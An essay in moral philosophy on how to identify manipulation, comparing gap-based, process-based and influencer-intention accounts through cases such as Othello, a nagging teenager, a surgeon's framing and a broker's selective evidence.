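# Identifying manipulation without knowing a person's interests

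## What manipulation is and how a person's interests enter into it

Manipulation is influence on a person's choice that seems to be neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Its exact definition has been disputed since a handful of philosophers and political theorists took up the subject around 1980. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantively revised March 2026), introduces manipulation with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to force her. He could instead charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or let her see that he will sulk if she does Y. The entry lists ten such tactics, all of which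 people ordinarily call manipulation. It allows that the details could change this judgement. For example, making Tonya feel guilty about Y may not be manipulative if Y is seriously immoral.

Inon (2022), in *Benign Manipulation in Education*, describes ideal reasoning as a form of persuasion in which the influencer offers facts, evidence and arguments that really justify the belief or action, and does not manufacture the reasons himself. A coercer does manufacture them, typically by making a threat, and makes sure that the other person sees it. Manipulation is only part of what lies between persuasion and coercion. Someone who dresses up for a job interview, for example, hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, but few people would call that manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the task of distinguishing manipulation from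 related forms of influence the demarcation problem. They add that a purely negative definition ("influence that is not coercive") requires clear accounts of coercion and persuasion, and nobody has very good ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?), and *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) divides the theorist's task in much the same way. An influence can be manipulative without being wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and her interrogator, Irving, tricks her into revealing where, he manipulates her, but most people would think him justified. Patricia Greenspan uses a gentler case, in which Tom Sawyer feigns enthusiasm for whitewashing a fence until his friends pay to do it for him. He manipulates them but does no harm. Still, the answer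 to one question constrains the answer to the other. Anyone who defines manipulation as all influence besides persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that it is wrong to wear a suit to a job interview to make a good impression.

A person's interests fairly obviously matter when we evaluate manipulation, since harm to the target makes it worse. It is much less obvious whether we also need to know what the person wanted, or what was good for her, to identify manipulation.

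### The gap view

Each of Irving's tactics, if it works, causes Tonya to do X when she had planned to do Y. A natural view is that manipulation consists in this difference between what a person wanted to do and what somebody caused her to do.

Two early versions of this gap view appeared in 1980. Vance Kasten, whose definition Inon quotes and criticises, wrote that manipulation occurs when there is "a difference in kind" between what a person intends to do and what he actually does, and the difference can be traced to someone who misled him. Robert Goodin, in his book *Manipulatory Politics*, described manipulation as power exercised deceptively and "against the putative will of its objects", and used these two conditions as a test for it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, explains the putative will as the decision the target would have made without the manipulation.

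Those two glosses differ slightly, and the difference matters for the baseline, the state of the person with which one compares the influenced state. Suppose a shopper walks into a store with no plan and buys a television because the salesman lies about it. She had no earlier intention to compare with her purchase, but there is still a decision she would have made without the lie. Now suppose someone intends Y on Monday and would have switched to X by Tuesday unaided. If a manipulator gets him to choose X before he would have switched, his act differs from his plan but not from what he would have done anyway.

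Neither Kasten nor Goodin thought a gap was enough, since Kasten also requires misleading and Goodin requires deception. More recent writers sometimes define manipulation by the gap with fewer further conditions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives a legal sense of the word as inducing someone to take a course of action they did not originally intend, as when a trader buys a stock at an artificially inflated price. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), a paper on interface designs that steer users, says that a successfully manipulated person does something they would not otherwise do. It does not require that the change go against the person's will, though it notes that much of the literature does.

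The bare version is much the same as an existing definition of power. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined one person's power over another as the extent to which he can make her act differently from how she would have acted without him. Noggle points out that this definition covers physical force, coercion and rational persuasion as well as manipulation. So a gap between how someone acts and how she would otherwise have acted is, alone, a sign of successful influence in general.

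Goodin's deception condition was meant to supply this further element, but it has not held up well. Noggle's counterexamples include the Daisy advertisement of 1964, which showed voters a small child counting flowers and then a nuclear explosion, suggesting that Barry Goldwater might start a war. People often cite it as a paradigm of political manipulation, yet its appeal to fear does not seem deceptive. Nagging and peer pressure need no deception either. Nor does redrawing electoral districts to one side's advantage, which seems just as manipulative when the dominant party does it openly. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, likewise holds that Goodin's definition conflicts with considered judgements about the concept. But dropping the deception condition because of such cases leaves only the second half of the test, which depends heavily on what "putative will"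 means.

### Four readings of what a person wanted

A man in a restaurant wants the chocolate cake. He has been on a diet for a month and, if he stopped to think, would choose to stick to it. But he is dieting because of a blood test that the laboratory mixed up with another patient's, and if he knew that, he would give up the diet and order the cake. Perhaps that much sugar is bad for him anyway, whatever he would want if he knew about the mistake. A waiter talks him out of the cake. Has the waiter caused him to do something other than what he wanted?

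It depends on the reading:

- On the momentary reading, what counts is the want he has when the waiter arrives. He wanted cake, so there is a gap.
- On the reflective reading, what counts is the want he would endorse if he thought about it. He would endorse the diet, so there is no gap.
- On the informed reading, what counts is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. He would want the cake, and the gap is back.
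- On the welfare reading, what counts is what is good for him, whether or not he wants it. If the sugar really is bad for him, the gap disappears again.

Writers on manipulation use all four readings, often without saying which. The phrase "did not originally intend" suggests the momentary reading. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, uses the reflective reading when it defines manipulation as exploiting people's cognitive or emotional processes to serve the objectives of the system or its designer rather than the user's "reflective interests". The philosopher Allen Wood comes close to the informed reading. In a passage that Inon quotes, he describes manipulation as upsetting the ways of choosing that people would approve of after thinking that was "lucid and free of error". The fit is not exact, because Wood is talking about ways of choosing,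 and a way of choosing that a person would endorse can still lead her to choose badly. Anne Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, includes a clause about effects "typically not in her self-interest", which is closest to the welfare reading.

The readings require different knowledge about the person. For the momentary reading, it may be enough to ask the man or watch where his hand is going. The reflective reading requires a view about which of his wants are his own, which is the subject of theories of autonomy. The welfare reading requires a theory of what makes a life go well. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, already reported a widespread consensus, shared by liberals and radicals despite their other disagreements, that wants and interests are not the same thing, but there was no such consensus on what interests are.

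Interests can also be intrinsic or instrumental. An intrinsic interest matters to or for a person for its own sake, while an instrumental interest matters only as a means to something else. Suppose a woman wants to catch the 9:15 bus because she wants to see an old friend. A neighbour tells her, truthfully, that the 9:15 isn't running. She no longer wants to catch the bus but still wants to see her friend, and it would be odd to complain that the neighbour had led her away from what she wanted. Ware describes the political version, in which a citizen wants the results of a policy but doesn't want the policy itself because they don't know how it would lead to those results.

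This makes it tempting to say that only a departure from someone's intrinsic interests should count as a gap. I doubt

 it, the woman might answer, if she found out that the neighbour had lied because he wanted someone to share his taxi. She still gets to see her friend, so he has done nothing to her intrinsic interest, and he has tricked her all the same. An onlooker would also struggle to apply the rule. Someone who sees her walking to the stop can't tell whether the bus is a means or whether she happens to love the ride.

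### Six test cases

Most philosophers who work on manipulation test definitions against cases. Six cases are enough for most purposes, and four of them are disputed or awkward.

- Othello. In Shakespeare's play Iago poses as Othello's friend and convinces him, partly by planting a handkerchief, that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Othello kills her. Jongepier and Klenk treat this as a core case of manipulation.
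- The nagging teenager. A teenager wants a new phone and goes on asking until a parent gives in. Nothing about it is hidden. People commonly call this manipulation, but Ware denies that a parent who understands what a child is up to can claim the child manipulated him. The parent may have given in to a kind of blackmail, and the responsibility stays with him.
- The surgeon's framing. A surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, when she could have said that 10% die. The fact is the same, but some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear the first wording, and the surgeon chooses it because she thinks the operation is best. She has to use some wording, which is why some defenders of such nudges see no manipulation here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a commuter in a packed subway car, where some bumping is inevitable, who deliberately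 bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door.
- The kept resolution. Tonya has decided, on her own and after thought, to leave an abusive partner. Now she is tempted to go back. Irving uses one of his manipulative tactics to stop her, and she stays away.
- The smoking warning. A health agency prints a graphic picture of what smoking does to the body. A smoker who knew all the facts already feels disgust and fear, and puts the packet down. The picture works on emotion and adds no information, yet it doesn't seem obviously manipulative.
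- The honest adviser. Tonya is about to accept a job in another city. A friend who has lived there tells her, truthfully and because he thinks she would like to know, that rents have doubled and that the only flats she could afford are ninety minutes from the office. She no longer wants the job.

Honest advice is a problem for the view that the gap is sufficient for manipulation. Tonya wanted the job but turned it down after her friend advised her against it. On the momentary reading, the gap is as wide as any that Irving could produce, and it is plainly traceable to her friend. Kasten and Goodin can both say that he didn't manipulate her, since he neither misled nor deceived her, but then the extra condition alone distinguishes his advice from manipulation.

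A defender of the gap view might switch to the informed reading and argue that Tonya would not have wanted the job had she known about the rents, so her friend moved her towards her informed want and opened no gap. This gets the case right, but it relies on the claim that Tonya cares more about money and time than about the work itself. If she would have taken this job at any rent, and turned it down only in a moment of discouragement, the informed reading gives the opposite result for the same conversation.

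In the case of the kept resolution, it is unclear whether there is a gap at all. On the momentary reading there is one, because Tonya was inclined to go back and Irving stopped her. On the reflective reading there is none, because she had resolved to stay away, and presumably there is none on the welfare reading either. On the informed reading, it depends on facts that neither of them may have, such as whether the partner would hurt her again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes what Irving does as manipulation. It suggests that he is not wrong on balance, but that it would have been better to find another way to help her. Jongepier and Klenk make the general point that manipulative influence can bring a person's urges into line with her higher-order desires (her desires about which desires to act on). Someone who adopts the reflective reading therefore has to say either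 that Irving does not manipulate Tonya or that manipulation can happen without a gap.

Going back to the momentary reading doesn't help much. On that reading, the kept resolution, the smoking warning and the honest adviser all involve a gap. On the reflective reading, none of them does, assuming that the smoker would rather quit and that Tonya stands by her decision about the job. Yet only Irving seems to be manipulating anybody. Since each reading treats the three cases alike, whatever sets Irving apart presumably has to do with how he went about it.

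### The dilemma

Examining only the process of influence, without considering interests, may not be enough to identify manipulation. Suppose Tonya's prospective employer pays for housing near the office, and a second friend, who wants the job for himself, tells her exactly what the honest adviser told her and doesn't mention the housing. Everything he says is true, and Tonya understands it and reasons from it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that merely selecting true information might be manipulative, and this seems a clear case. But the honest adviser also left things out, such as the weather and the name of the mayor. To say that the housing mattered and the mayor's name did not, one has to know something about what Tonya cares about.

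The second friend's motive does set him apart, but often nobody can see it. Inon gives the example of a customer who has little way of telling whether a shoe seller recommends a pair because she thinks it is the best for him or because it has the highest margin. So a test that ignores interests may be unable to tell advice from manipulation, at least when the manipulator says only true things.

A test that uses interests needs a theory of them, and there is no agreed theory. The four readings led to alternating verdicts on the same waiter and slice of cake. If we simply stipulate one reading, the person applying the test may substitute their own opinions for the target's interests. Sarah Skwire made roughly this complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, suggesting that they call certain sales practices manipulative because consumers end up making choices that Akerlof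 and Shiller themselves find irrational. Even an agreed theory of interests would not be enough to distinguish manipulation from coercion, which, as Jongepier and Klenk observe, typically frustrates people's interests too.

Work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend) raises a further difficulty. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post, starts from the observation that a human's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation. If so, the baseline may be vague before anyone interferes with it, and the interference may then move it. The post looks for a principled line between counsel and manipulation, and concludes that the way people ordinarily draw it is deeply incoherent.

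## Tests that look only at how the influence works

A process test for manipulation looks only at how the influence works, meaning what the influencer says or does and what happens in the target's mind between that and the choice. One reason to want such a test is that officials may have to identify manipulation before they can work out what a person's interests are. Alan Ware's 1981 article, *The Concept of Manipulation*, remarks that demands for public agencies to prevent manipulation are commonplace in political life. According to Morriss (1982), in *Manipulating Manipulation*, Ware also held that governments and courts working out a person's interests may override his wants only where somebody has manipulated those wants. An official following this rule would be reasoning in a circle if she needed to know the person's interests to identify the manipulation.

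Process tests also distinguish the honest adviser, the friend who talks Tonya out of a job by telling her the truth about rents, from a manipulator, which was hard to do on the gap view. He passes every test below because he hides nothing from her, gives her facts to reason about and puts her under no pressure.

### Hidden influence

Ware proposed an early test of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, an influence is manipulative when it is covert, meaning that the target doesn't know or understand how the influencer is affecting her. Alan Strudler similarly proposed in 2005 that the manipulator changes what a person does through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it.

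Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an especially influential version in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it if she tried to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are both open. A robber using coercion, for example, needs his victim to see the gun. Deception is one kind of hidden influence (their example is someone who gets a partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from a parent). Other kinds work on desires and emotions, or on biases such as the tendency to do what everyone else seems to be doing.

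To apply the test, an observer has to know whether the influencer meant to influence the target, what the target noticed at the time, and how hard it would have been for her to notice more. This can be difficult to find out, but apart from the clause about vulnerabilities, the test doesn't require knowing what she wanted or what was good for her.

The test works well for Othello, since Iago's plan would fail if Othello saw what Iago was doing. It also correctly counts the smoking warning as not manipulative, because every smoker knows what the picture on the packet is for. The surgeon's patient hears every word, but she presumably doesn't notice that "survive" affects her differently than "die" would, so by this test the surgeon manipulates her, which seems defensible. Susser and colleagues say much the same about a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, and they add that the good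 a manipulative influence does may still justify it.

Ware's test obviously misses the nagging teenager, since it implies that a parent who understands what the child is doing isn't being manipulated. In reply to such cases, Susser and colleagues say they suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to do it covertly and failed. Once the target notices the attempt, she can weigh it like any other factor in her decision. Someone who often makes such attempts may be a manipulative person, but strictly speaking he hasn't manipulated anyone who notices what he is doing.

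This fits a clumsy flatterer but not the teenager, who never tried to hide anything and whose method works better the more the parent notices it. Guilt trips can also work when they are noticed. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, cite Anne Barnhill's argument that a person can be fully aware that someone is working on her guilt and still feel guilty and act on it. They also appeal to ordinary complaints. Someone who watches an outdoor documentary and then sees advertisements for camping gear may complain that the advertisements are manipulative, and she doesn't seem to be misusing the word just because she noticed them.

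Jongepier and Klenk mention two replies a defender might give. One is to reclassify open guilt trips as coercion. The other is to say that a person swept up in a first date knows in one sense, but not in another, that the other person is trying to influence her. Neither reply helps much with the teenager. The parent can say no, so it is hard to call this coercion, and he is tired rather than swept up.

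A test based on covertness alone would also count too much as manipulation. Suppose a maths teacher puts the easy problems at the top of a worksheet to give the class confidence, and no pupil ever notices. Few people would call this manipulation. Under the 2019 definition it isn't, because she exploits no vulnerability. Susser and colleagues apply the same condition to nudges, asking both whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits vulnerabilities or tries to correct them. They regard a nutrition label as harmless because it encourages people to slow down and decide with more information.

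The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a nutrition label might subtly lead people to choose food by health rather than by taste. Whether that corrects a fault in a shopper's decision-making depends on how much she cares about health and taste. If lunch is the one pleasure of her day, the label may distract her from what matters to her.

One repair for the open cases is to require only that the intention be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. The idea is that a person who knows that somebody is influencing her, but is wrong about what he wants, may examine the influence less carefully than she otherwise would. This describes Othello, who knows that Iago is telling him things about Desdemona, and Tonya, whose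 second friend gives her true information about rents because he wants the job himself.

A test that requires hidden influence doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a phone and openly says he wants one, or adolescents who press a classmate to smoke. Whitfield requires only plausible deniability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it isn't obvious that nagging works, or counts as manipulation, only when the person doing it could deny what he wants.

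The repair also changes what an observer has to know. The second friend says the same words as the honest adviser, so an observer cannot tell from the conversation which of them is speaking. Whitfield's definition also requires that the manipulator try to get the target to want or do something other than what he believes she already wants. This is the gap view with the manipulator's belief as the baseline, so an observer no longer needs to know what Tonya wants but does need to know what her friend believes she wants.

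### Bypassing reason

Another common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this means the influence produces behaviour with no input from the target's deliberation. The usual examples are hypnosis, conditioning and a subliminal message to drink Coke, all assumed to work far better than they probably do. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) adds two examples from the literature on free will. In Harry Frankfurt's, a character named Black can determine another man's choices by acting directly on that man's brain. In Alfred Mele's, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an unproductive academic into loving hard work.

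The strict test depends less on interests than any other test here. An observer only has to find out whether the target's deliberation contributed to what she did. But the test excludes nearly everything that people call manipulation, including all ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya, because the targets still deliberate. Othello reasons badly, but he treats the handkerchief as evidence. The parent decides that buying a phone is better than enduring another month of the same behavior. The surgeon's patient weighs the risk she has heard about.

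Eric Cave's work on "motive manipulation" would widen the test slightly to include appeals to unconscious motives. But Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation is of this kind, and the wider test would still not cover Irving's tactics.

A looser reading counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. Its best-known wording comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This reading covers the cases of Othello and the surgeon, and it explains why manipulation seems to be an affront even when it takes nothing from the target.

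On the loose reading, the smoking warning is also manipulation, because the smoker already knew the facts and whatever the picture adds is not information. The same goes for the suit at the job interview and for the Golden Rule, under which people imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Anyone who accepts this and calls some manipulation harmless still has to say what separates the harmless kind from the rest, which is much the same problem.

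Raz says manipulation "perverts" the way a person makes decisions, and the health agency could reasonably object that its picture hasn't perverted anything. Whether it has depends on how the smoker ought to make decisions when nobody interferes. If a little disgust is a sensible response to a diseased lung, the picture may have improved his decision-making.

Several writers therefore look for a reading in between. In *Manipulation and Influence*, Dunstan (2023) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Dunstan applies this definition to a perfume advertisement that shows beautiful people living in luxury and gives no reason to buy the perfume. The definition seems about right in that case, but as he says, someone still has to explain how much engagement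 is sufficient. A jingle presumably engages a buyer enough for chewing gum but not for a mortgage, because the buyer has more at stake in a mortgage.

The other way to save the smoking warning is to widen "reason" to include emotions that fit the situation. There are independent grounds for this. Jongepier and Klenk observe that a negative emotion can be a rational response to injustice, and that people can have good beliefs and feelings that didn't come from careful thought. But an observer then has to judge which emotions fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this is close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

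### Good reasons in a manipulator's hands

Gorin argues that the whole approach is mistaken. He rejects the view that manipulation necessarily bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities, by which he means the capacities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own beliefs and values, adjust to new information, and act on the result. He considers several meanings of "subvert", each of which requires an observer to know more about the person than the last.

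Some manipulation seems to work through people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. For example, a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. He seems to manipulate them, but he relies on their ability to infer that he is one of them.

Perhaps subverting someone's rational capacities means causing a state of mind in which those capacities can't work properly, as officials do when they frighten the public into accepting a bill. Gorin gives a counterexample in which a doctor has a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, who insists on a treatment that he considers futile and doesn't intend to give her. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it. He influences her through a bias she already had, without causing her to panic.

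Subversion might instead mean preventing the capacities from doing their job of helping a person achieve her own ends, given her present beliefs and values. This definition gives the right answer about Ms Jackson, but only because we know she wants every chance of a longer life. If she had dreaded hospitals and doctors had kept talking her into treatments, the same true sentence might have helped her do what she wanted. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a doctor uses a frame to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits the patient's own considered judgement. He thinks the doctor does nothing wrong but still manipulates her patient.

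Another case involves no bias. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them, and kills himself. He reasons from his own beliefs and values at every step.

One could reply that Jacques had no good reason to die, whatever he believed, and that our rational capacities are really for guiding us towards what we have reason to do. But an observer who uses this standard has to know what Jacques really had reason to do, so he is no longer looking only at how the influence works. The same is true of accounts that define manipulation as a failure to track reasons.

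Gorin thinks that even this isn't enough. He builds on the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work, so a bad reason may serve them as well as a good one. Gorin adds that a manipulator will use good reasons when they work better. Someone might plan to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time, and spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You had good reason to believe what he told you, and you acted well on it, but Gorin thinks that he was manipulating you throughout.

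A defender of the process test could reply that the man was preparing to manipulate you but never did. A recording of the two months would contain only good advice, and you would be better informed for having listened. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't help with James. He wasn't saving a lie for later, and he had finished whatever he did to Jacques by the time Jacques died. If he manipulated Jacques, his reason for choosing those arguments is presumably what made it manipulation, and accounts based on the influencer's attitude start from such reasons.

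### Pressure short of coercion

None of this explains why nagging is manipulative, so some writers turn to pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a physician who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he agrees to take it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that the target can hardly refuse.

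According to Dunstan, a coercer makes every alternative but one unacceptable, while a manipulator who uses pressure makes an alternative less acceptable without ruling it out. The nagging teenager manipulates in this way, by making refusal so tiresome that buying the phone becomes the better choice. The parent who gives in may therefore be reasoning well. Irving would also be manipulating Tonya if his threat to sulk kept her from going back to her partner.

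To apply the test, an observer compares the options before and after the influence and asks how much worse the influencer has made one of them. The observer can't answer without knowing something about the person choosing. For example, the threat of a sulk makes an option much worse for a close friend but no worse for a stranger. Dunstan makes the same point about the border with coercion. The threat of a small scar might leave a very vain man with no acceptable alternative, while a man with tattoos on his face might not mind it.

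Pressure is a poor general test for manipulation. It misses Othello, since Iago attaches no penalty to anything, and it misses the surgeon and the second friend. It also includes much that nobody calls manipulation, such as a cigarette tax, which makes smoking less attractive without making it impossible. Dunstan imagines a library user who keeps a favourite room to himself by making it uncomfortably hot for everyone else, and concedes that locking the door would do just as well. He is willing to call this manipulation but finds it hard to distinguish from any other kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most of the writers who discuss pressure say only that some manipulation takes this form. Othello may therefore not count against their view, but the cigarette tax should if they think that pressure short of coercion is always enough for manipulation.

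### Deception or weakness

In 1978, Joel Rudinow initially defined attempted manipulation as trying to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then argued that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Pressure was therefore already covered by playing on a weakness, so his final definition included only deception and playing on a weakness.

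This is an improvement. It excludes the cigarette tax, since the government isn't aiming at anybody's weakness when it raises the price. Iago lies to Othello and also plays on his jealousy. The teenager counts on the parent's exhaustion, and the surgeon counts on a bias. The word "supposed" means that the weakness needn't exist, so an observer has to know what the influencer believed the target was like.

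Deciding which traits are weaknesses is harder. The teenager may be playing on the parent's tenderness towards his child. A child with a broken arm appeals to the same tenderness, and nobody would say she was exploiting a weakness. Tenderness seems to count as a weakness when it leads the parent to do something he has no good reason to do. The smoking warning raises the same problem. Its picture works through disgust, and whether a smoker's disgust is a weakness depends on whether acting on it makes him better off.

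A more familiar complaint about Rudinow's definition, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that joining trickery to pressure with an "or" doesn't explain what makes both of them manipulation. Several later philosophers have followed Rudinow anyway, and they could reply that there may be nothing to explain, because the word covers two kinds of influence. But without a common principle, the definition gives no guidance on some cases. One of Dunstan's examples is a government that cuts its welfare bill by making the application forms so complicated that many poor people never finish them. The officials tell no lies, so anyone who thinks they are manipulating the applicants has to decide whether confusion counts as a weakness or whether the definition needs a third category.

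Patricia Greenspan describes manipulation as partly coercion and partly deception, so her account requires both elements, whereas Rudinow's requires only one of two. Many manipulators do use both, as when someone exaggerates how much a person's friends will disapprove of her. But some manipulation involves only one. A group of teenagers can press a classmate to smoke without telling him anything false, and a magician can misdirect an audience without putting anyone under pressure.

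### True evidence and a worse choice

A process test may have little to detect, as a numerical example shows. A saver has to put her money in one of two funds. She expects the first to return 1% and the second 2%, but they actually return 1/2% and 2/3% respectively. She is too optimistic about both but ranks them correctly, so if nobody interferes she will choose the second and earn 2/3%.

A broker now shows her a long and accurate record of the second fund's returns and says nothing about the first. Reasoning as a good statistician would, she lowers her estimate for the second fund from 2% to about 2/3% and keeps her estimate for the first at 1%. The first fund now looks better, so she switches to it and earns 1/2%. The broker's evidence has cost her 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6 of a percentage point.

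Her beliefs are now more accurate, because she was wrong about both funds and is now wrong about only one. In general, let m₁ be her estimate of the first fund's return, and let t₁ and t₂ be the true returns. After seeing only the evidence about the second fund, she switches to the first fund if t₂ < m₁. Switching leaves her worse off if t₁ < t₂. So true evidence of this kind harms her whenever t₁ < t₂ < m₁, as in this example, where 1/2 < 2/3 < 1.

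If the broker did this to collect a commission on the first fund, it seems natural to say he manipulated her. But he told her nothing false, put her under no pressure, and fully engaged her reason. She knew he was showing her evidence and could see which fund it was about.

If the first fund had really returned 3/4%, the same conversation would have raised her return from 2/3% to 3/4%, and the broker would have helped her. A transcript of what he said and a perfect record of how she reasoned would be identical in the two cases, so only someone who knows the payoffs can tell which one is misdirection.

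A defender of process tests can still point out that the evidence was lopsided. A rule that brokers must show the same amount of evidence about every option would have protected the saver, because her estimate for the first fund would have fallen to 1/2% and she would have stayed where she was. Such a rule is workable for two funds with published returns. It is less clear what it would require of a friend giving advice about a job, who has to leave out most features of the alternatives.

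The saver may also correct the harm herself if she can choose again each month. Once she has held the first fund long enough, she will see that it returns less than 2/3% and switch back. People don't usually get a second try at choosing a job or an operation.

Describing the outcomes as "payoffs" also tacitly assumes that the saver wants the higher return. That is a safe guess about money. But if she had wanted to keep her savings out of tobacco, and only the second fund held tobacco shares, an observer who knew both returns exactly would still get the case wrong.

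### How interests come back in

Process tests rarely mention the target's interests, but they depend on a few ordinary words that are difficult to apply without them.

One is "relevant". As the second friend's silence about the housing showed, what is relevant depends on what Tonya cares about. Requiring advisers to give every relevant reason on both sides wouldn't help, because they would still have to know which reasons were relevant. And Dunstan reports that Mills denies that people generally have such a duty.

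Judging whether an emotion is appropriate also involves assumptions about a person's interests. Deliberately making someone feel guilty is not always a guilt trip, because she may have done something wrong. Dunstan contrasts a person who is terrified of every small spider with one who finds a deadly spider in her bed. The second person's fear is appropriate because the spider could kill her, but calling it appropriate assumes that she has an interest in staying alive. The same assumption about smokers makes the smoking warning easy to defend.

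The example of the parent's tenderness showed the difficulty with "weakness." "Vulnerability" avoids only part of it, in that psychologists can show that someone is susceptible to a frame without asking what is good for her. If a patient accepts an operation when told how many people survive it, and refuses when told how many die, an observer can tell that the wording affects her, but not which answer is the mistake. So he can't say whether a surgeon who chooses the word "survive" is exploiting her vulnerability or making up for it.

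## Tests that look at the mind of the influencer

Several philosophers have made the influencer's state of mind the test for manipulation. To apply such a test, we need to know what the influencer believes about the target, or doesn't bother to find out, but not what is good for the target. For example, the surgeon who chose the word "survive" probably has an opinion about whether it leads her patient into a mistake or out of one. She may think that patients panic when they hear "die" and that "survive" helps them see the risk accurately. Or she may think the operation is a bad choice for this patient but want to fill her operating list.

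### Leading someone astray by one's own lights

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from eight cases, including a swindler who poses as a policeman, an adult who sulks until his friend gives way, and Satan tempting a fasting Christ with bread. In another, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Noggle proposes that all eight involve an attempt to lead somebody astray. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting, or further away if it is already off, as most people's levers are.

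Beliefs should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to the relevant facts and no others. Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do, so tempting her is manipulative. Emotions should fit the facts, and they should draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Noggle uses this last ideal to explain sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. He is trying to make his preference count for more than it should when the choice is hers. He isn't trying to give her a false belief, since she already knows what he wants.

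Words like "relevant" and "appropriate" caused trouble for the process tests, and Noggle doubts that anyone has an objective standard for them. He prefers to use the influencer's view of the target's ideal settings rather than the target's own. On his account, an influencer acts manipulatively if he tries to move the target away from what he thinks is ideal for her, even if he is wrong.

Noggle gives two arguments for this choice. The first is that lying works the same way, since someone who asserts what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. The second is that it makes little sense to prohibit manipulation if people can't tell when they are doing it. Influencers know what they think is relevant to someone else's decision, even if they don't know what is actually relevant.

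This test distinguishes Tonya's two friends. The one who wants the job for himself thinks the free housing matters to her decision, and he hides it. The honest adviser leaves out the mayor's name because he thinks it doesn't matter. A third person can apply the test without working out what Tonya cares about. Similarly, a broker who believes he is steering a saver into the worse fund acts manipulatively, whichever fund turns out to pay more.

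The test also explains why the same technique can seem manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. Noggle says that a psychologist is doing therapy when using conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs. A speaker is engaged in moral persuasion when describing starving children vividly to make a listener feel as sad as the speaker thinks the suffering warrants. The smoking warning passes the test for the same reason, provided the health agency thinks smokers are less afraid than they should be.

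Even welcome and truthful information can fail the test. In a case adapted from one of Noggle's notes, a woman and a chemist are at dinner with a third person whose affection they both want. The woman tells the chemist about a new finding in his field, and he is grateful. But she knows that he will now brood about his work for the rest of the meal, and that this habit annoys the third person.

### Bad reasons and the target's will

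Claudia Mills proposed a similar test in 1995. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she describes a manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good", while knowing they are bad. Iago's use of the handkerchief fits this description. Noggle acknowledges a debt to Mills but thinks her test misses manipulators who don't try to persuade anyone. Skinner's students, for example, offered him no reasons.

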